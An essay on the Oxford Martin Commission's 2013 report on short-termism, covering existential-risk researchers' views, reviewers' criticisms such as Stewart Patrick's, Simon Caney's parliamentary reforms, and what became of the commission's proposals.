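Beckstead and Ord, who also worked on the brief, explain why they worry more about technology than about nature. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. Humans have no similar record of surviving nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century, or engineered viruses.

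The evidence for the danger from pathogens includes experiments, but for AI, Beckstead and Ord relied mostly on opinions. In 2001, Australian researchers altered mousepox, normally a mild disease in mice, and accidentally made it kill 60% of them, including animals immune to the original virus. On AI, Beckstead and Ord cite a 2012 survey of leading researchers in which the median answer gave an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" result from human-level AI, but only 29 of the 100 researchers replied. A panel of about 20 AI researchers in 2009 had been sceptical of such scenarios. Beckstead and Ord concluded that the question deserved more study, and they conceded that pandemics were then a greater threat than the risks they described.

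### Rees in both camps

Martin Rees, the astronomer on the commission, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, according to the Bullaki Science Podcast's *On the Future*. Two days before the commission reported, the School published Rees's *We must guard against global catastrophes* (2013), which explains why society must prepare for the risks of an interconnected world. In a film from the same year, *Our final century*, he worried that new technologies could let a few people, or even one, do global damage "by 'error or terror'".

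In *The world in 2050*, Rees called for more expertise to separate credible threats from science fiction, while warning that "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable". He said in the Research Comms Podcast's *Astronomer Royal, Lord Martin Rees, on a life of public engagement* that researchers' work would be more than worthwhile if it cut the probability of such catastrophes by one part in ten thousand. He may well be right given the stakes, though nobody could measure so small a change.

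Rees also shared the commission's wider concerns. In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) wrote that it would be shameful to leave future generations "a more depleted and more hazardous world". "Depleted" fits the commission's worries about natural resources, and "hazardous" fits those of the existential-risk researchers.

### Special institutions or general reform

Both groups blamed short-termism. The policy brief lists short election cycles and the absence of future people from politics among the reasons for neglect, and it recommends making governments accountable to future generations. The groups disagreed about what to prioritise. The commission mainly wanted to repair government and cooperation in general, with CyberEx as one partnership among several. The researchers wanted governments to treat extreme technological risks as a class and build defences specifically against them.

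The researchers proposed that companies that make DNA to order screen it for dangerous sequences, that laboratories doing risky research be required to insure against catastrophic accidents, and that scientists be able to report safety concerns anonymously. They also suggested an independent review of extreme risks, modelled on the review of the economics of climate change led by Stern, another commissioner.

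Nobody knows which technology will cause the next disaster, so general reform has the advantage that a competent government that people trust is useful against any of them. A specialist body may also warn for years without the power to make anyone act. But rebuilding trust or reforming the United Nations could take decades, whereas a parliament could require DNA screening within a year or two. Even a government that planned far ahead might spend its money on pensions and flood defences, because those problems are familiar and an engineered pandemic has never happened.

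The two positions later grew closer. *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017) describes Oxford research, supported by the Finnish foreign ministry, that called for international teams to manage catastrophes and for commitments in international law. The research also suggested a declaration of current generations' responsibility to manage risks for the future, which would fit well with the commission's ideas.

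COVID-19 gave each side some support. In 2014 the researchers had recommended monitoring for new pathogens and funding vaccines that could be adapted quickly to new diseases. The first COVID-19 vaccines came into use within a year of the outbreak, partly because scientists had spent years developing methods for making such vaccines, work that general reform in 2020 could not have replaced.

Technical preparation was not enough in the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index rated the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries, yet both had very high death tolls. Rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine doses, and members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. These were failures of leadership, trust and cooperation, much like those the commission had described. The pandemic is less informative about existential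 risk, because the virus killed only a small share of the people it infected.

The history of AI is clearer evidence in the specialists' favour. Bostrom's institute took the risks of AI seriously when few other academics did. According to Ough, two researchers who had spent time there, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Every major large language model now relies on it. Yet the institute closed in April 2024, after 19 years, and in its closing statement it blamed growing administrative obstacles from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

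## What reviewers disputed and what became of the proposals

Most reviewers accepted the commission's list of problems but doubted that politicians would act on its remedies. Stewart Patrick, who worked on global governance at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, set out these doubts most fully in *Looking Past the Inbox* (2013). He thought that reports by panels of eminent people tended to lack imagination and substance, but he called this one a welcome exception. He learned little from its section on megatrends, because US intelligence officials had described much the same trends a year earlier in *Global Trends 2030*. But he thought its analysis of the obstacles was original and its proposals were even better.

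He thought the report's weakness was a lack of political realism. The commission asked elected leaders to put distant, global interests ahead of what their voters wanted now, and he found no thorough account of what would induce them to do it. He questioned how anyone would persuade India's parliament to abolish the farm subsidies that peasant communities depend on. He also said the commission had ignored clashes between national interests, never used the word "sovereignty" and failed to say who would lead the world at a time of relative American decline.

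Larry Elliott of the *Guardian* was sceptical too, in a column reprinted as Raw Story's *Saving the planet from short-term thinking will take 'man on the moon'* (2013). He thought the ideas deserved serious consideration but were "easier said than done", and wrote that even the easy cases had stalled. The Doha round was still stuck, although all of the WTO's 150-plus members wanted freer trade in principle. The United States was still holding up a change to give China, India and Brazil more say in the International Monetary Fund, which hardly anyone denied they should have.

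Both the Doha round and IMF reform later made some progress. In December 2013 WTO members agreed to simplify customs procedures, which the commission had recommended, though they had been negotiating this since 2004. The rest of the Doha round faded away, and in 2015 ministers could not agree to reaffirm it. The US Congress approved the IMF reform in December 2015, five years after the IMF's governors had.

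### How well Patrick's charges hold up

Patrick went too far in saying the commission was silent on competing interests. It blamed some past failures on vested interests, and it discussed how shifts in power between countries could lead to new forms of cooperation. But the vested interests it named were the tobacco, coal and oil industries, not states. According to Marien, it advised against seeing the relationship between the United States and China as a threat and wanted the two countries to work together. This advice is sensible but doesn't settle what either country should give up. A country with a veto in the UN Security Council loses influence when others get one too, however well everyone understands the problem.

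He also accused the commission of believing that ignorance is the main obstacle to agreement. This is mostly wrong. Lamy said nearly the opposite at the launch, and the five obstacles include short political cycles and outdated institutions, which would remain even if everyone were well informed.

The commission's examples of leadership don't answer Patrick's criticism, because he meant something different by the word. The commission gave leadership much of the credit for past successes and cited individuals such as Nelson Mandela, Gandhi, Churchill, Martin Luther King and Brundtland. Patrick was thinking of great powers, which can pay for an international order and put pressure on countries that resist it, as the United States did in the 1940s.

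The commission had a better answer on sovereignty. A government that joins a creative coalition signs no universal treaty and can leave, so it gives up very little freedom of action, and governments outside the coalition can't veto what the members do. This approach works well when members benefit even if nobody else joins, as when a city cuts its energy bills by insulating buildings. It works much less well when the costs are local and the benefits are spread worldwide, because the countries that most need to act can stay out.

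Patrick called the appeal for shared global values naive. Governments may understand one another perfectly well and still disagree about censoring the internet or intervening in another country to protect civilians. Marien was more sympathetic to the idea but expected progress to be slow and difficult. He thought Americans would be suspicious of any universal agenda.

Patrick considered incentives the main gap. The commission did want to change them, for instance by publishing scores for long-term performance. It also had a partial answer to his question about India, since it wanted to redirect subsidy money to the poor. But farmers would have to believe that the new payments would continue. In 2021 India's government repealed three laws on farm markets after about a year of protests. The laws had not abolished any subsidy, but many farmers feared that the government would end guaranteed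 prices next. The commission had identified such distrust as an obstacle.

### Independent bodies and Caney's reforms for parliaments

The commission's other answer to the problem of incentives was to take some decisions, or at least some reviews, away from politicians who face elections. Simon Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, doubts that this works. He cites research by Christopher Adolph that found it a myth that independent central bankers take a longer view than politicians. Independent bodies can also be short-lived. Israel created a commission for future generations in 2001 and abolished it in 2006, and Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, founded in 2000, closed in 2011. Politicians who find such a body inconvenient have an incentive to abolish it, so making it independent doesn't remove the problem.

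Caney, a political philosopher then at Oxford, proposed changing what elected politicians have to do. His package has five parts:

- A new government would publish a manifesto on how it planned to deal with long-term problems.
- A parliamentary Committee for the Future would examine every policy and could summon ministers, including the prime minister.
- On regular "Visions for the Future" days, the government and the opposition would have to defend their plans in public.
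- An independent council, chosen by professional associations of scientists and scholars, would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies.
- Government departments would track progress towards long-term goals and judge results over many years.

He cites *Now for the Long Term* for the last of these. This is a documented case of the commission's influence, though the Oxford Martin School, which set up the commission, also supported his research with a grant.

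The first three parts build on the example of Finland, which set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, as the Finnish MP Oras Tynkkynen (2014) recalls in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*. Caney would give his proposed committee more power than Finland's, because Finland's does not examine every policy.

His plan relies on politicians' dislike of looking unprepared and does not require them to become less selfish. If they know that a committee will question them about the 2050s, they have a reason to prepare an answer. Having to set out concrete steps also makes it harder for them to put things off. Patrick had asked for this kind of mechanism.

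But embarrassment is a weaker incentive than losing an election. Caney cites a study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra on Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005. He reports that citizens paid 15 times as much for work after the disaster as preparation would have cost. Healy and Malhotra also found that American voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. A minister could impress the committee and still lose votes by building flood walls. Caney's reforms would probably help most with problems that politicians neglect because nobody asks about them, and less with policies that voters oppose, such as cutting Indian farm subsidies.

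### What other reviewers found missing

Marien admired the report's breadth and called it a model for combining disciplines. He wanted any update to pay more attention to the media, which prefer sensation and personalities to policy, and to universities, which he considered too specialised. He suspected these two might be the biggest barriers to a common vision. The commission had discussed the decline of independent journalism, but none of its 15 proposals was aimed at the media or universities. The omission is odd, because three commissioners came from the media, and James Martin had founded the School partly out of the same frustration with specialists.

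Angus Hanton, co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, a British think tank on fairness between generations, noted that the commission had no young members. The commission was worried about young people turning away from politics, and a panel made up mostly of former office-holders was unlikely to encourage them to take part, though young members could not have spoken for people born in 2100 either. Hanton also reports that the range of subjects surprised some of the audience at the launch. Stern, for example, argued for making some foreign aid conditional on measures that help the young, such as schooling and vaccination.

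In *The bonfire of the humanities?*, the introduction to their 2014 book *The History Manifesto*, the historians Jo Guldi and David Armitage called the report the most ambitious diagnosis of short-termism so far. But they complained that the panel had no historians and took most of its evidence from the previous 30 years, which they saw as a symptom of the short-termism the commission was trying to cure.

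Their complaint is stronger for some subjects than for others. Recent cases are probably the best guide to how nearly 200 states negotiate today, but a short record of inequality can mislead. Thirty years of American data show a rise, while a century of data shows a long fall before it, which suggests that the rise is not inevitable.

The Conversation wrote that the most important proposals, such as ending subsidies and investing in the young, were also the hardest and least defined. Jakob von Uexkull of the World Future Council, a campaign group that had contributed to the report, told the launch audience that governments could abolish fossil-fuel subsidies immediately. Both may be right, since ending a subsidy can be very hard politically even when it is legally simple.

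### Downloads and meetings

Someone at the launch asked why the report wouldn't be ignored like so many others. According to Hanton, the commissioners replied that its findings were topical and that people were fed up with the lack of progress on climate change. They also promised to present their ideas around the world.

They kept that promise. In November 2013 Lamy took the report to Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, and they discussed how it might contribute to the development goals that would follow in 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Pascal Lamy takes 'Now for the Long Term' to the United Nations* (2013). Commissioners also shared it with Herman Van Rompuy, President of the European Council, and Christine Lagarde, head of the IMF. The School's *Pascal Lamy highlights the Oxford Martin Commission at Columbia University* (2014) describes a lecture he gave on the report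 to 200 students and staff in New York in April 2014. The School counted 34 events in the first year.

It also reported more than 500,000 downloads by the end of November 2013, more than 800,000 within four months of the launch and more than 900,000 by 1 May 2014. If these figures are roughly right, interest faded quickly, from about half a million downloads in the first six weeks to only about 100,000 in the ten weeks before May. For the anniversary in October 2014, the Oxford Martin School said that people had accessed the report online "well over one million times", which may be a looser measure than downloads.

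None of these figures measures influence. One person can download a file several times, and many people never open what they download. A few finance ministers who changed their budgets because of the report might also matter more than a million attentive readers. Showing influence would require evidence such as a law or budget whose drafters drew on the report.

Endorsements are not much better evidence. In the Oxford Martin School's brochure, the report was praised as bold and "actionable" by Nancy Birdsall, President of the Center for Global Development, one of the think tanks Goldin and Day had visited during the consultations. The School also wrote that a range of world leaders had endorsed the report, but in its anniversary article it did not name them or say what they had agreed to do.

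### The four proposals that the School pursued

By October 2014 the School was working on Worldstat, the climate coalition, the long-term index and Fit Cities.

**Worldstat** became a much more modest plan in May 2014, when statisticians and people from international organisations, foundations and the media met in Oxford and agreed that the world needed a watchdog to campaign for trustworthy statistics. The commission had wanted an agency that would carry out inspections. A working group began drafting a proposal for possible funders. In 2015 Swanson and Badiee still described Worldstat as a recommendation, and there is no sign that it ever opened.

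A United Nations expert group also proposed a "world statistics cloud" for sharing data, according to UN Data Revolution. Its aim was similar to that of the Oxford commission's proposal, but many statisticians wanted better data for development, so the group may not have taken the idea from Oxford.

**The climate coalition** progressed further. The Oxford Martin School's *Advancing creative coalitions at the C40 Cities Mayors Summit* (2014) reports that Trevor Manuel presented it to a summit of the C40, a network of large cities. In July 2014 the School brought possible partners together, according to its *Leaders on climate action meet to discuss proposed new coalition* (2014). The C40 and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of large companies, strongly supported the idea, and the School started approaching governments.

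Five years later the same two organisations helped launch an alliance of mayors and chief executives, together with CDP, a charity that collects environmental data from companies and cities. WBCSD's *Landmark City and Business Climate Alliance Launched at World Mayors Summit* (2019) credits a London scheme as the model. The 2014 talks may have helped the partners get to know each other, but nobody has documented this. The alliance brought together cities and companies but not the G20 countries, which were always going to be the hardest part of C20-C30-C40.

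After a meeting with the head of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the School began working with the OECD on a narrower version of the **long-term index** that would cover countries but not companies or international institutions. The two were still deciding on its scope and method in October 2014, and it is unclear how the talks ended.

The **Fit Cities** proposal had reached the office of Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London. Piot led discussions about a meeting of mayors in London, and the School's staff were following up with health officials. It is unclear whether the mayors ever met. A similar network, the Partnership for Healthy Cities, began in 2017 with money from Michael Bloomberg's foundation. Bloomberg had campaigned against smoking and sugary drinks as Mayor of New York long before the commission reported, so the network has an obvious origin outside the commission.

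### The other proposals

Some of the remaining ideas came about because governments were already working on them. European Union countries agreed on a youth guarantee in April 2013, six months before the commission recommended one, and later extended it to everyone under 30. The OECD's July 2013 plan against corporate tax avoidance led to rules that require large multinationals to tell tax authorities where they earn their profits, which goes further than the voluntary exchange the commission proposed.

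Governments can easily reverse reforms, as happened with discounting in the United States. In 2023 the US government lowered the standard discount rate for judging regulations to 2%, mainly citing lower interest rates rather than the commission's moral argument. The Trump administration withdrew the change in 2025.

The commission wanted to abolish fossil-fuel subsidies, but they grew. The International Energy Agency estimated that support for fossil-fuel consumption passed $1 trillion in 2022, a record, as governments protected households from high energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. The commission had observed that crises often push governments to act, and in this crisis many of them acted by spending more on subsidies.

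### Later institutions for future generations

Wales passed its Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. The law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a commissioner who can review their work and make recommendations but cannot veto anything. FDSD's *Political institutions and policymaking* reports that the law's goals are changing local and national administration. (FDSD is a British charity that works on democracy and sustainable development.)

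The documented influence runs from Wales to the Oxford commission, rather than from the commission to this law. Hanton reports that Peter Davies, Wales's Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, had contributed to *Now for the Long Term*, and the Welsh government had published its plans for a law in December 2012, ten months before the report came out.

Campaigners had long wanted a senior UN official to speak for future generations. Lamy said at the launch that he would welcome a UN high commissioner if the post drew more attention to the issues and reduced bureaucracy. In September 2024, UN members adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations. They took note of Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for a special envoy but did not create the post themselves. Guterres had proposed both the declaration and the envoy in 2021, and no known document links either to Lamy's commission.

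The European Union has had a commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, since December 2024. He also covers youth, culture and sport, and was asked to prepare a strategy on fairness between generations, planned for 2026.

Experience with such bodies partly supports both Patrick and the commission. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examines what climate policy can teach about them. International IDEA, the intergovernmental organisation that published the study, says in its summary that no single reform can overcome short-termism. It recommends combining constitutional protection, parliamentary procedures and independent oversight with scientific advice and public participation. It also advises these institutions to build networks in politics and the media, because a body without allies is easy to ignore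 or close.

The British Parliament has moved more slowly than Wales. In 2018, FDSD proposed a House of Lords committee on future generations. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan added the argument, in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, that catastrophic risks from technology are a matter of justice between generations. They looked for lessons in Finland, Singapore and elsewhere, including countries that had abolished their institutions for future generations.

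According to *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy* (2026), by the School of International Futures (SOIF), the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which oversees the other select committees, concluded in 2024 that the government's failure to think ahead had destroyed public confidence in democracy. SOIF supports a parliamentary Committee for the Future and wrote in March 2026 that the idea was gaining momentum. Caney had thought that his version, in which every policy would have to pass through the committee, was clearly achievable, but a decade later British campaigners were still trying to get any such committee set up.
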